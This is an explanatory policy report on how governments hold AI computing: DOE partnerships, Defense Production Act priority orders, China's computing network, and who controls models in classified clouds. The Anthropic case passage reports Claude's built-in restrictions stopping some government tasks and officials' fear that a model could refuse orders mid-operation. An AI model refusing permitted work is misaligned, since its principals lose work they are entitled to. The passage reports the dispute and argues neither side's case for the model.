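By July 2026 the mission had produced mostly funding and organization. The department had chosen 278 projects to fund, and the White House put federal commitments at more than $5 billion, as Burt reported in *DoE Fires The $5 Billion Starter Gun For Its AI-Targeted Genesis Mission* (2026). A consortium the department set up in May had more than 340 members, including 157 companies and 142 universities. Most of the announced research problems are civilian, such as finding the causes of chronic disease and improving the power grid, but one is to design weapons systems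 faster. Some computing that the government describes as scientific could therefore serve military purposes without being classified.

Even $5 billion would fall short of the estimated cost of Solstice, and the money has to cover much more than computers. Company contributions have been small by comparison. Microsoft offered $60 million, of which $40 million is credit for computing and AI services over three years. At $4 per accelerator per hour, that credit would run about 380 accelerators continuously for the three years. The credit pays for metered use of Microsoft's machines and doesn't add to the computers the laboratories own.

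### Public by site, private by owner

The TOP500 ranking lists computers by the site that hosts them. El Capitan's site is listed as "DOE/NNSA/LLNL," where LLNL is Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory. That method would count Lux as a public system at Oak Ridge. A count by owner would make Lux private if Oracle or AMD owns the chips, and a count by funder would have to divide it between the Department of Energy and its partners.

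Each of the three labels could be correct for its own purpose, but they cause problems for datasets that mark every AI cluster as either public or private. If Oracle owns Lux, for example, a researcher who takes Lux from a list of laboratory supercomputers and then adds Oracle's reported chip total has counted Lux twice. None of the labels shows the share of computing time that the government controls.

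| Machine | Owner | Who gets the time | Is the full agreement public? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lux | Not announced; possibly Oracle or AMD | Government researchers and the companies, in undisclosed shares; no weapons work announced | Apparently not |
| Discovery | Presumably the government | Researchers the department selects; no announced share for companies or weapons work | Apparently not, though the department held a competition |
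| Equinox and Solstice | Not announced; possibly Oracle | Government researchers and industry, in undisclosed shares; "security" is a stated purpose, but no weapons work announced | Apparently not |
| Venado | The government | The three weapons laboratories, for national security work; no announced share for OpenAI | Apparently not |

### Speed, cost and competition

The department argues for partnerships mainly on the grounds of speed, expecting them to cut the time needed to set up a supercomputer from years to months. The Oak Ridge machines seem to offer only limited support for this. Lux was live about 13 months after the announcement, while Discovery will take more than three years to begin operating, but AMD already had the chips for Lux, and Discovery depends on a generation that was still in development. An ordinary purchase of existing chips might have been nearly as fast. Lux also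 went live well after its early 2026 target, although parts of it may have been in use sooner. Equinox has missed its first date too.

The cost argument is stronger. A partner that pays for the chips also takes on much of the risk that they will become outdated, and the laboratory gets computing it might not otherwise have been able to afford. Sharing can also give scientists access to a larger machine. A laboratory with a quarter of Solstice's hours could, if the agreement allowed it, run one job on all 100,000 chips for a quarter of the time. If it bought 25,000 chips instead, the same job would take about four times as long.

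The department has not announced the terms that would show whether the public is getting a good deal. When Energy Secretary Chris Wright introduced the Oak Ridge machines, he described Discovery as the result of a competition and Lux as "a new commonsense approach." The announcements for Solstice and Equinox don't mention a competition either. The department may have considered several companies privately, but without rival bids it is hard to know whether another partner would have offered more computing for the same site and electricity. The department has at least worked with competing chipmakers, AMD at Oak Ridge and Nvidia at Argonne, but Oracle is a partner in all three shared machines.

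Senator Elizabeth Warren has raised a related concern about dependence on Nvidia. In April 2026 she wrote to the defense and energy secretaries about the company's purchase of SchedMD, whose software their supercomputers need, according to the Senate Banking Committee (2026). SchedMD's best-known product, Slurm, schedules the jobs in a supercomputer's queue. Warren worried that Nvidia could make rival chips harder to use, and her letter was not about how the department chose its partners. On a shared Nvidia machine, though, the company could supply the chips, use some of the computing time and own the software that divides that time. The operator would still set the rules for the queue, so Nvidia could not simply move its own jobs to the front, but a laboratory might struggle to switch to another supplier.

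Some of the missing terms could become public through the Genesis order, which requires the energy secretary to develop standard partnership agreements and to report to the president every year on the scope and results of public-private partnerships. The first report was due by November 24, 2026, but the order does not require the secretary to publish it or to include each company's share of computing time.

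## Priority rights over ordinary commercial capacity

Callable capacity, the weakest hold a government can have on computing power, stays in commercial use until the government claims it. In the United States, the right to claim it can come from the Defense Production Act or from a contract in which a cloud provider promises the government priority.

### How a rated order works

Title I of the act lets the president require companies to accept federal contracts for materials and services and fill them first, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026). Title III provides financial support, such as loans and purchase commitments, to help companies expand production. News reports describe the use of either title as invoking the act, so the two are easy to confuse. For example, the Department of Energy's *Energy Department to Use Defense Production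 Act Funding to Restart American Refinery* (2026) announced up to $150 million of Title III money for oil refineries, which is a subsidy rather than a priority claim.

The Commerce Department writes the priority rules for most industrial goods and services, and the Defense Department places most of the orders under them. A purchase becomes a rated order when the buyer adds a priority rating, a delivery date, a signature and a statement that the order is for national defense. The supplier must normally accept the order and may not charge more than it would for a comparable unrated one. It can refuse a buyer who won't meet its usual terms, or an order for something it doesn't supply. If it can't deliver on time, it must reject the order and offer the earliest date it can meet.

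The Interior Department issued separate procedures for rated energy orders in December 2026, and willful violations of them are a crime, according to Headwaters Wire's *Interior issues interim rule setting Defense Production Act energy priority procedures* (2026). An agency that claimed a data center's machines might need to use these procedures too if electricity were short.

Orders rated DO take priority over unrated orders, and orders rated DX take priority over both. Only programs that the secretary or deputy secretary of defense has approved, such as those for nuclear missiles, can use the DX rating. A supplier has to rearrange its work only as far as it must to meet the delivery date, so even a DX order doesn't automatically go first.

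Ratings also pass down to suppliers. If the Air Force places a DO order for AI servers, the server maker must put the same rating on all but small orders for accelerators, memory and power supplies, and its suppliers must do the same. The act doesn't bind foreign companies, however, and TSMC makes most of Nvidia's advanced chips in Taiwan, where a rating has no legal force. A rating could still apply to chips in American warehouses or at TSMC's factory in Arizona.

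Rated orders are routine in peacetime. The Defense Department has estimated that it places about 300,000 a year, mostly for weapons, parts and supplies. Controlling a whole market is much harder because the president must first find that a material is "scarce and critical" and that the military cannot otherwise get enough of it without causing hardship in the civilian market. The statute applies these conditions only to controls on general civilian distribution, although the Congressional Research Service presents them as conditions on Title I generally. The government would therefore have to meet them to ration accelerators among all American buyers, but not to claim some of one provider's servers.

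Title I also allows allocation orders, which the government rarely uses. One type, a set-aside, requires a company to hold back capacity for future rated orders. A set-aside imposed on a cloud provider would turn callable capacity into reserved capacity.

### Chips, servers and cloud time

The priority rules cover services as well as goods, so they could apply to cloud computing. An agency that placed a rated order for cloud time could be given machines that existing customers are using, whereas a rated order for servers would get it new machines sooner without affecting those customers.

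Priority ratings almost certainly apply to chip orders often, because the rating on an order for a radar or a missile also applies to orders for the electronics inside. The evidence for AI servers and cloud services is much thinner. The Congressional Research Service's account of recent uses covers vaccines, munitions, minerals and energy, but not computing. This omission is only weak evidence that agencies have never rated a cloud order, since a routine DO order attracts no attention. The standard federal form for buying commercial products and services has a box for the rating, so the Defense Department could count its rated cloud orders.

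The best-known use of the Defense Production Act on AI computing was President Biden's October 2023 order requiring companies to report large computing clusters and plans to train very powerful models. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Such reports would help a government find machines in a crisis, but they gave it no right to use them. Threats to use the act against an AI company have concerned access to its models, not its spare servers.

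The act originally also let the government requisition property, but Congress allowed that power to expire in 1953, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense, a budget watchdog. The government can still use the act to make a cloud company sell it computing time, but not to take over the data center. The Communications Act of 1934 lets the president take control of wire communication facilities in wartime, with compensation, but the courts have not settled whether data centers qualify.

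### A law that keeps expiring

On December 5, 2026, the Defense Production Act was in force but due to expire on December 11. Congress has to renew most of the act periodically, and lately has done so a few months at a time. After a lapse in October and November 2025, Congress extended it to January 30, 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2025). The annual defense bill then extended it to September 30, according to the Service's 2026 report of the same title. The latest extension, to December 11, is in the stopgap spending bill reproduced by GovInfo. President Trump signed that bill on September 2, according to GovCon Wire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts*.

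During a lapse, agencies cannot issue new rated contracts or add ratings to old ones. According to the law firm Haynes Boone, they can arguably still place rated orders under IDIQ contracts that already had a rating. Rating an IDIQ contract before a lapse could therefore help a department keep its claim on cloud capacity.

An earlier lapse, from October 1990 to August 1991, covered the whole of the Gulf War. President George H. W. Bush kept the priority system going with an order based on older military procurement laws. Those laws refer to products and materials, so they might not support a claim on cloud services.

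H.R. 7688, a House bill, would renew the act until September 2031 but limit Title I to declared national emergencies, natural disasters and public health emergencies. The House Committee on Financial Services approved it 41–0 in April 2026, and it had no Senate companion by August. The limit could end many routine peacetime ratings, but it might do less to protect cloud customers in a crisis, because the president decides when to declare a national emergency.

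### A provider with 100 units

Suppose a cloud provider has 100 units of capacity and has sold 95 of them for $10,000 a month each. An agency then places a rated order for 20 units for one month, starting soon. The provider has five idle units but must take the other 15 from customers. The ratings of the orders it has already accepted determine which customers lose capacity.

| The 95 units already sold | New DO order for 20 | New DX order for 20 |
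|---|---|---|
| All unrated | 5 idle units and 15 from unrated customers | The same |
| 10 unrated, 85 under earlier DO orders | Only 15 units available, so the provider must reject the order and offer a later date | 5 idle units, 10 from unrated customers and 5 from DO customers |

If all 95 units are unrated, the provider's sales rise from $950,000 to $1 million a month, because the government pays the normal price and fills the five idle units. The customers who lose the 15 units bear most of the cost. If they could find replacements at $15,000 each, they would pay an extra $75,000 a month in total. In a crisis, there might be nothing to rent. A company that lost 15 of the 60 units it was using to train a model would have to restart from a saved copy and continue at no more than three quarters of its earlier speed.

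Those customers would have trouble suing the provider, because the act protects a company from damages for what it does to comply with a rated order. The Congressional Research Service lists the section that grants this protection among the few in the act that never expire. The provider might still owe refunds for service it didn't deliver, and could lose customers who no longer trust it.

During the Vietnam War, McDonnell Douglas delivered dozens of jets late to Eastern Air Lines and blamed the priority it had given to military production. Eastern sued, and a jury awarded it about $24.5 million. In *Eastern Air Lines v. McDonnell Douglas* (1976), a federal appeals court set the verdict aside and held that informal government pressure, like formal priority ratings, could excuse the delays.

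### Priority by agreement

A contract can settle in advance who will give up machines. The provider in the example could promise the government 20 units on a day's notice by keeping them empty, but it would lose $150,000 a month in sales. It could instead rent 15 of its 95 sold units at a discount to customers who agree to give them up when asked. If it charged them $7,000 a unit, it would lose only $45,000 a month. The government would probably have to cover either loss by paying a retainer or giving the provider other business.

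The Defense Department already has such an arrangement with airlines. In the Civil Reserve Air Fleet, airlines promise planes for emergencies and in return can compete for peacetime military business. The department has activated the fleet three times, most recently in August 2021, when it called up 18 aircraft for the evacuation from Afghanistan. A cloud version would need more preparation because the department would have to set up accounts, network links and security approvals beforehand.

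In July 2025, the Trump administration's *2025 AI Action Plan* (White House, 2025) recommended that the Defense Department make agreements with cloud providers and other operators to "codify priority access to computing resources in the event of a national emergency" (quoted in Defense One, 2025). Breaking Defense understood this as a way for the department to keep using commercial computing in wartime. Defense One wrote that the plan "grants" the department this access, but that overstates its effect. The plan is not formally binding, as the law firm Latham & Watkins pointed out, and it places no obligation on cloud companies that have not signed an agreement.

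According to CSET, a Georgetown University research center, the plan mentions the Defense Production Act in connection with investment in advanced manufacturing. For cloud access, however, the White House seems to have wanted negotiated agreements rather than ratings. That makes sense, because an order that a rating puts first still needs the technical preparation.

It is unclear whether the department has signed any of these agreements. No agreement or law codifying priority access was widely known by early December 2026, but the terms could be in an unpublished contract. Until such a contract becomes public, outsiders can't tell how much capacity it would cover, how quickly the provider would have to deliver that capacity, or who could declare the emergency.

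The plan also proposes developing spot and forward markets for computing, which might reduce the need for special rights. The White House noted that companies seeking large amounts of computing often have to sign long-term contracts with the biggest cloud providers. In a forward market, a buyer agrees on a price now for computing it will receive later. The department could then buy capacity for a particular month as it buys fuel, and other customers would know not to rely on that capacity.

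Companies that plan for emergencies together risk breaking antitrust law. The Defense Production Act gives them a defense if they act under a voluntary agreement that the government has approved, and this provision doesn't expire. Shipping companies already use such agreements to promise sealift capacity to the military. In a memorandum of June 11, 2026, Trump found that conditions "may pose a direct threat to the national defense or its preparedness programs," as quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump invokes defense production act, citing limited capacity, supply chains*. The act requires this finding before the government can begin arranging voluntary agreements. The memorandum was about munitions and supply chains, but the government could use the same procedure to bring rival cloud companies together to plan for a wartime shortage.

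### China's national computing network

China's government has a larger role in deciding where computing capacity goes. In February 2022 it completed the layout for East Data, West Computing, a program to move computing work from crowded eastern cities to western provinces with cheaper land and electricity. The program has eight national hubs and ten data center clusters. In December 2023 the National Development and Reform Commission and other agencies issued a plan for a single national computing network, with a target for the hubs to provide more than 60 percent of the country's new computing capacity by the end of 2025.

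Such a network could help officials find idle machines and send work to them. But the plans mainly concern economic development, and connecting a private data center to a national network doesn't by itself give the army computing time at that center.

Under China's National Defense Mobilization Law of 2010, the state can requisition civilian resources, including equipment and facilities, once it has ordered mobilization and its reserves prove insufficient. It must return them after use where possible and compensate owners for direct losses. The US Defense Production Act has not gone this far since 1953. China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 also requires organizations to support intelligence work, even without mobilization, but it doesn't specifically mention computing capacity.

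Officials can also influence companies without using these laws. In *Beyond Ownership* (2015), the legal scholars Curtis Milhaupt and Wentong Zheng argued that ownership is a poor guide to state control in China, because large private firms depend on the state and carry out its policies much as state-owned firms do. In September 2025, for example, the *Financial Times* reported that China's internet regulator had told companies including ByteDance and Alibaba to stop buying one of Nvidia's chips. If officials can tell a private company which accelerators not to buy, they can probably also ask it to make room for a government computing job.

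There is no well-known case of the Chinese state requisitioning a private company's AI cluster for the armed forces. Elsa Kania and Lorand Laskai warned in *Myths and Realities of China's Military-Civil Fusion Strategy* (2021) that American officials often exaggerated how far Beijing had merged its civilian and military technology sectors. The warning predates the recent growth in AI, but it is a good reason not to count all of Alibaba's computing capacity as military.

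China may also need to use its formal powers less often. Reuters reported in July 2025 that many newer Chinese data centers were running at 20 to 30 percent of capacity, and that officials were planning a network to sell the surplus. If the provider in the earlier example had sold 30 of its 100 units, a government could take 20 of the unsold units without displacing anyone. But much of the idle Chinese hardware may be old or badly suited to training large models, so a military might still have to displace commercial users to get the best clusters.

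### Counting capacity before the government calls it

The right to claim thousands of commercial accelerators in a crisis strengthens a state even when it isn't using them. Companies that know about this right may also cooperate without an order. A count that left out this capacity would understate how strong the United States and China would be in a long war.

Counting all of it as state-directed would be worse, because the company and its customers decide how to use the machines until the government makes its claim. Almost any commercial accelerator in the United States could in principle receive a rated order, so including them all would put CoreWeave's gigawatt of commercial computing in the same category as Amazon's Top Secret regions. The total would also change whenever the act expired, even if the hardware stayed the same. It would have fallen sharply in October 2025 and recovered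 in November.

It is better to list callable capacity separately and move a machine into the state's share only when the government starts to decide its use. A rated order for 20 units would add 20 units to that share while it lasted, and a set-aside would add the capacity the provider must hold back. If a provider agreed to supply 20 units in an emergency, they would stay listed as callable until the emergency came, unless the provider had to keep them empty. Informal requests are the hardest to record. If a provider moved customers off 20 units because an official asked, the government would be directing those machines even without a rated order.

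## Who controls the machines and the AI models inside classified systems

In a typical classified region, a cloud company owns the hardware, the government decides who may use it, and a separate AI company may have trained the model that runs on it. Each can block some of what the others want. The government usually makes the final decision about what runs there, but it relies on the companies for maintenance and new models.

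### How the parties divide control

| Part of control | Who usually holds it | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Title to the hardware | The cloud company | It cannot rent the machines to the public |
| Physical access | The cloud company's cleared staff | Government security officials set the rules and can inspect |
| Administration | The cloud company runs the machines and networks; the agency runs its own accounts, applications and data | The agency must trust staff it does not employ |
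| Encryption keys | The agency, in devices that the cloud company operates | Machines must decrypt data to work on it |
| Job scheduling | The agency chooses the jobs; the cloud company's software assigns machines to them | Other agencies may want the same machines |
| Model weights | The AI company owns the rights; a copy sits in the region | The AI company cannot reach that copy |
| Model updates | The AI company trains new versions; the government decides whether to install them | Neither can force an update on the other |
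| Usage rules | The parties to the contract | The AI company may have no way to check compliance |
| Power to shut the service off | The agency, for its own use; the cloud company, in practice, for the machines | The AI company can only withhold future versions |

A particular contract can move any of these powers.

Encryption gives the agency strong control over its stored data. A key is a secret number that turns scrambled data back into readable data, and cloud companies usually keep customers' keys in tamper-resistant devices that apply a key without revealing it to staff. If the agency deletes its keys, its files become unreadable, even though the company still has the disks. But an accelerator needs readable data, so the machine has to decrypt a file before a model can summarize it. While the file is decrypted, the agency depends on the machine's design and the honesty of the cloud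 company's administrators to keep anyone else from reading the machine's memory.

Scheduling matters most when machines are scarce. Quotas and reservations settle some conflicts between agencies in advance, and senior officials presumably settle the rest.

The AI company has the least control inside the region. It owns the rights to the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, but it has to hand over a copy. On Amazon's Bedrock service, AWS runs that copy in accounts the AI company cannot enter. The government doesn't own the copy either, and its license normally lets it use the model but not take the weights and run them wherever it wants.

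A cloud company's administrators could switch off the machines, but they would be cleared employees working in a guarded building, and doing so would break a contract and perhaps the law. A company could more realistically stop supplying a classified region with spare parts, security fixes and people who know the system. The region would then gradually fail, and the government has few employees who could run it alone. If an AI company stopped sending new models, the old one would keep working but would soon fall behind its competitors. The government could turn to another supplier or try to compel the first with a rated order under the Defense Production Act.

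### What a company can see across an air gap

When somebody uses an AI model over the internet, the request goes to servers run by the AI company or its cloud partner. The company can log the request, scan it for signs of misuse, refuse to answer and close the account. With an air gap, the request stays on the classified side and never reaches those servers. The company's ordinary employees have no clearance to read it, and moving a log out of the classified region would require a review for classified content. A cleared employee who saw the log inside could not discuss it with colleagues outside.

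The best public description of who controls AI models inside classified systems comes from Anthropic's lawsuit against the Defense Department. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Anthropic trains its commercial models to behave well, runs software that can detect and sometimes stop harmful use, and requires customers to agree to a usage policy. Claude Gov, its version for national security customers, has only a limited form of the detection software. The software records a risk score for each prompt but cannot intervene, and Anthropic cannot see the scores.

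The effects of training are in the weights, so if Anthropic trains a model to refuse a task, the copy behind the air gap will tend to refuse it too. But the usage policy relies on the customer keeping its promise to follow it. The district court found that Anthropic cannot directly see how the department uses Claude and has no technical means of enforcing its rules. Anthropic would have to learn of a violation from the customer, a contractor or the press.

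The cloud company can see somewhat more than the AI company. It has to meter use to bill the agency, so it knows roughly how many accelerator hours or model requests the agency consumed. Billing data doesn't show what the agency used them for, such as translating newspapers or choosing targets.

### How commercial models reached classified networks

Bloomberg reported in May 2024 that Microsoft had put OpenAI's GPT-4 in a cloud cut off from the internet for US intelligence agencies. Microsoft had worked on the project for 18 months. The model could read files but did not learn from them, which kept one user's secrets out of another user's answers. About 10,000 people could in theory use it, but the agencies still had to test and accredit it.

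US intelligence and defense agencies also began using Claude in 2024. That November, Anthropic, Amazon and the software company Palantir announced that agencies could run it in Palantir's system for data classified up to Secret. The Defense Department has used Claude Gov through partners' platforms since March 2025. Anthropic received a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting. According to the district court, Anthropic's only role on the department's systems is to deliver the model to the department or a main contractor.

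In June and July 2025, the department's AI office signed agreements worth up to $200 million each with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Elon Musk's xAI. As with the cloud contracts, these ceilings are a poor measure of computing capacity, because the companies were to develop and adapt AI for the department.

In December 2025, the department opened GenAI.mil, a website where its roughly three million personnel can use commercial AI models. Google's Gemini was the first model offered, and the department then announced that it would add xAI's Grok and OpenAI's ChatGPT. GenAI.mil is for unclassified work, including controlled information at IL5, so its user count doesn't measure AI use on classified networks.

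In a January 9, 2026 memorandum, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language in every contract for AI services. The government was then using OpenAI models as well as Claude on classified systems. Microsoft had its isolated GPT-4 service, and the nuclear weapons laboratories were running OpenAI's o3 on Venado. Press reports that February often described Claude as the only leading model on the military's classified systems, which may have been true of the Defense Department's everyday work.

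In February 2026 xAI reportedly accepted the department's terms for classified work, and OpenAI announced its own agreement. OpenAI said that the department could use its models for all lawful purposes, but only through the cloud, with safety software that OpenAI controlled and with cleared OpenAI staff involved. This arrangement could let OpenAI see more of what happens behind an air gap than Anthropic could. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called OpenAI's safety layer "safety theater" in a leaked memo to employees. OpenAI has not published enough about how the safety layer works for outsiders to judge it.

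On May 1, 2026, the department announced that a larger group of companies had agreed to put AI on its classified networks. The group included OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Nvidia and SpaceX, which had merged with xAI. With several models available on the same networks, the department can replace one without moving its data or buying new accelerators, so any single AI company has less power to insist on its own terms.

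### The conflict over Claude's usage limits

Anthropic's contracts for defense work had always prohibited using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous warfare, in which an AI system could pick a target and launch a strike by itself. The Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, worked under those limits for about two years. In fall 2025 the two sides began discussing Claude's place on GenAI.mil, and the department asked Anthropic to drop all its restrictions. Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept those two.

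Anthropic argued that Claude was not reliable enough to make lethal decisions. It objected to domestic surveillance partly on legal grounds, since AI can piece together information about people in ways that Congress did not foresee when it wrote the existing rules. Amodei accepted that the department makes military decisions and repeatedly offered to help it switch to another supplier.

Department officials replied that a company should not have a veto over lawful military operations. Under Secretary Emil Michael, who led the negotiations, also warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behavior during an operation. Michael said Anthropic's leaders had suggested in December that the department could call them in real time to ask for an exception. Then an Anthropic executive asked a contractor about Claude's use in an operation abroad. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses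 D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), press reports that Anthropic submitted to the court identified the operation as the January capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Anthropic suggested that the department had misunderstood the exchange, and Amodei told officials that the company did not object to the use.

The episode is consistent with what is publicly known about the air gap. A company that cannot see how a customer uses its model has to ask someone to find out, and the department treated the question as a warning sign.

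On February 24, 2026, Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept "all lawful uses." Otherwise, the department would label the company a supply-chain risk or try to compel it under the Defense Production Act. Anthropic refused. On February 27, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with a six-month phaseout for agencies such as the Defense Department. Hegseth then announced that no military contractor could do any business with Anthropic, and designated the company a supply-chain risk under two laws. Anthropic challenged the designations in two courts.

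| | San Francisco case | Washington case |
|---|---|---|
| Law | Section 3252 of Title 10 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Whose conduct can create a risk | An "adversary" who may sabotage or subvert a national security system | "Any person" who may sabotage or otherwise manipulate covered technology |
| Court | US District Court, Judge Rita Lin | US Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit |
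| Ruling | For Anthropic, August 27, 2026 | For the department, 2–1, September 25, 2026 |

In San Francisco, the department claimed that Anthropic could interfere with a running model, but it did not rebut Anthropic's evidence that the company could not access, alter or shut down Claude once a customer had deployed it. A deployed model does not change on its own. To update it, Anthropic has to train a new version, which the department and cloud companies test before anyone uses it in operations. On March 17 Michael swore that Anthropic might well shut Claude off during an operation, but a declaration a week later discussed only the risk from updates.

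Lin also pointed out that Michael had emailed Anthropic on March 4, the day after the formal designation, to say the two sides were "very close" to a deal. The district court concluded that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for criticizing it in public. Lin struck down the designation and blocked both Trump's government-wide ban and Hegseth's ban on contractors' dealings with Anthropic, but left the department free to choose another AI supplier.

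The appeals court reached the opposite result under the broader law. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote in the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) that restrictions Anthropic builds into Claude had more than once stopped it from performing tasks for government users. Lin had discussed one such incident, at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and found that the agency was using the commercial version of Claude, not Claude Gov.

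Katsas held that the law "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it," as quoted by Bot Mutiny, and did not accuse the company of bad motives. Under this reading, the lack of a remote "kill switch" did not decide the case, because the department would need new versions of Claude and Anthropic would shape each one. The majority also rejected the free speech claim, finding that the department had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that Congress meant the law to cover deceptive sabotage, not a supplier that openly enforces limits the government dislikes. She warned that any replacement for Anthropic would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same label.

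The evidence strongly supports Anthropic's position that it could not switch off a deployed model. The worry about updates is harder to dismiss. Testers can check how a new version responds to thousands of prompts but cannot try every situation that might arise in a war, so a model could pass its tests and still refuse an unexpected order. But every company's models carry this risk, and the department conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. The risk is a good reason to test carefully and keep a second supplier ready, but a weak reason to single out Anthropic.

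Anthropic could refuse to sell on terms it rejected, but it could not enforce its limits inside classified systems. Its refusal also put far more than its $200 million agreement at risk. It told the San Francisco court that the full set of measures could cut its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. The department could order Claude off its systems, but it gave itself 180 days to do so, which suggests that replacing the model was not simple. It also required Anthropic to continue providing service during the transition.

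Amazon and the other cloud companies kept ownership of their servers, and the department could still run other models on them. The dispute was over which model could run on the servers, and it was not evidence that the department had lost computing capacity. An estimate of state-directed compute would therefore be the same before and after the designation.

As of early December 2026, the Washington designation was still in force. On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, which was still open in November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects the full court to rehear the case because it has reversed rulings for the executive branch in three major cases since 2018.

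Contractors cannot use Claude in their work for the department. When the D.C. Circuit declined to suspend the designation in April, SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that they could still use it on other projects. Some may drop it altogether to be safe. In Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*, attorneys at Blank Rome advised contractors to consider doing so.

Lin cited news reports from around April that the National Security Agency, which is part of the Defense Department, had begun deploying Anthropic's Mythos model. That deployment is hard to reconcile with a finding that the company's products are too risky for the department's systems, although the agency may have used Mythos to look for security flaws rather than to run operations.

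### Microsoft, the Israeli military and Nimbus

On an ordinary cloud, a company has more power to stop a military customer. In August 2025 the *Guardian*, working with +972 Magazine and Local Call, reported that Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence agency, was storing recordings of huge numbers of Palestinian phone calls on Microsoft's Azure cloud. Much of the data was in the Netherlands. Microsoft, whose terms of service prohibit mass surveillance of civilians, hired lawyers to investigate. On September 25 its president, Brad Smith, announced that the company had disabled some cloud storage and AI services used by a unit of Israel's defense ministry.

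Smith said the investigators had found this by examining Microsoft's own records, such as accounts and internal messages, without looking at the customer's data. The *Guardian* had information that Microsoft could not obtain without breaking its privacy commitments to the customer. A few months earlier, an internal review had found no evidence that the Israeli military had used Microsoft's services to harm people in Gaza, though the company admitted that it could not see how customers used its software on their own servers. A cloud company can therefore miss a violation even without an air gap.

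The decision was a real but limited use of the owner's power. Microsoft kept its other contracts with the Israeli military. According to the *Guardian*, the unit had already moved the recordings out of the Dutch data center in early August, soon after the first article, and intelligence sources said that it planned to transfer them to Amazon's cloud. If so, Microsoft could not stop the surveillance by denying the unit its services.

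Israel had tried to prevent such a cutoff when it bought Nimbus, a government cloud that Google and Amazon agreed in 2021 to supply for about $1.2 billion. The companies built data centers in Israel for it. In October 2025 the same three news organizations reported that the contract barred Google and Amazon from suspending Israel's access, even if Israel's use of the cloud broke their normal terms of service. Microsoft had also bid for Nimbus but reportedly lost partly because it refused some of Israel's demands.

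The full contract is not public. Google has said that Nimbus is subject to its terms of service and is not meant for highly sensitive or classified military work. The reported contract terms suggest that Google's terms of service would not apply, at least where the two conflict. Neither company has publicly tested the contract terms by trying to cut off an Israeli agency.

If the reports are right, a company could still physically turn off the machines, but Israel could sue for breach of contract and might get a court order against the company's local staff. Israel would have a much better chance of keeping this service than Unit 8200 had of keeping Microsoft's. A researcher would have to read the contract's suspension clause to know how firmly a government holds its capacity.

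### Engineers in China and their American escorts

In July 2025 ProPublica reported that Microsoft had for years used engineers in China to help maintain cloud systems for the Defense Department. The rules allowed only US citizens and certain other approved people to handle the department's sensitive data. Microsoft met this requirement by hiring "digital escorts," Americans who worked inside the systems on the foreign engineers' behalf.

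Engineers in China described problems and supplied the commands to fix them. The escorts, who had security clearances, then entered the commands in the government cloud. Many escorts were not well paid and had much less technical skill than the engineers, so they could not reliably tell whether a command would repair a server or open it to an attacker. ProPublica did not show that any engineer had abused the arrangement. Microsoft said that its staff followed the government's requirements and that it had other safeguards against harmful commands.

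The systems held sensitive but unclassified data, at IL4 and IL5, so the story isn't evidence that engineers in China had worked on Secret or Top Secret regions. It does show why the administration row in the table above matters. The department controlled who could log in, but Microsoft chose who wrote the commands, which in practice mattered at least as much.

John Sherman, a former Defense Department chief information officer, told ProPublica that he probably should have known about the arrangement. ProPublica later found that a security plan Microsoft submitted to the department in early 2025 mentioned escorts but did not mention that the engineers were in China, so officials who relied on the plan could approve the system without learning who maintained it.

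Within days of the arrangement becoming public, Microsoft said it would stop using engineers in China to support the department's cloud. Hegseth ordered a review, and in August he announced an outside audit and a formal letter of concern to the company. Congress banned the practice in the annual defense law passed that December.

The department could act quickly because Microsoft wanted to keep its military business and could assign the work to people elsewhere. In a classified region, where cleared US citizens do the work, a foreign engineer would find it harder to get a command accepted. But a cloud company's public and classified regions run largely the same software, much of it written by engineers without clearances. The cleared staff who install an update still have to judge whether it is safe, and few of them can read all the code.

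## Why reserved capacity is hard to see in public records

Public records show only part of the computing power the US government controls. Secrecy rules keep some classified orders out of contract databases and budget documents. Ordinary accounting hides other orders, including unclassified ones, because cloud companies publish totals that combine government and commercial business.

Suppose an intelligence agency within the Defense Department reserves 2,000 accelerators for a year in Amazon's Top Secret cloud. At $4 per accelerator per hour, it would pay about $70 million, and at 500 accelerators per megawatt, the machines would need about 4 megawatts. The table lists the records where an outsider might look for this order.

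| Record | What an outsider would probably find | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Public notice of the purchase | Nothing | Secrecy |
| Federal contract database | Nothing | Secrecy |
| Intelligence budget | Two totals, together about $100 billion | Secrecy |
| Agency's financial statements | A broad spending category, possibly altered | Both |
| Amazon's annual report | Revenue for AWS as a whole | Aggregation |
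| Government lists of AI uses | Nothing | Secrecy |
| Permits and satellite images | A building, if the order required a new one | Neither; these records describe sites, not customers |

### Contract notices and databases

Agencies normally advertise large purchases in advance. A federal rule on orders for particular brands, reproduced on GovInfo, waives the posting requirement when disclosure "would compromise the national security." A contract doesn't qualify merely because the supplier needs access to classified material. An officer who skips the notice must therefore believe that the notice itself would reveal something sensitive.

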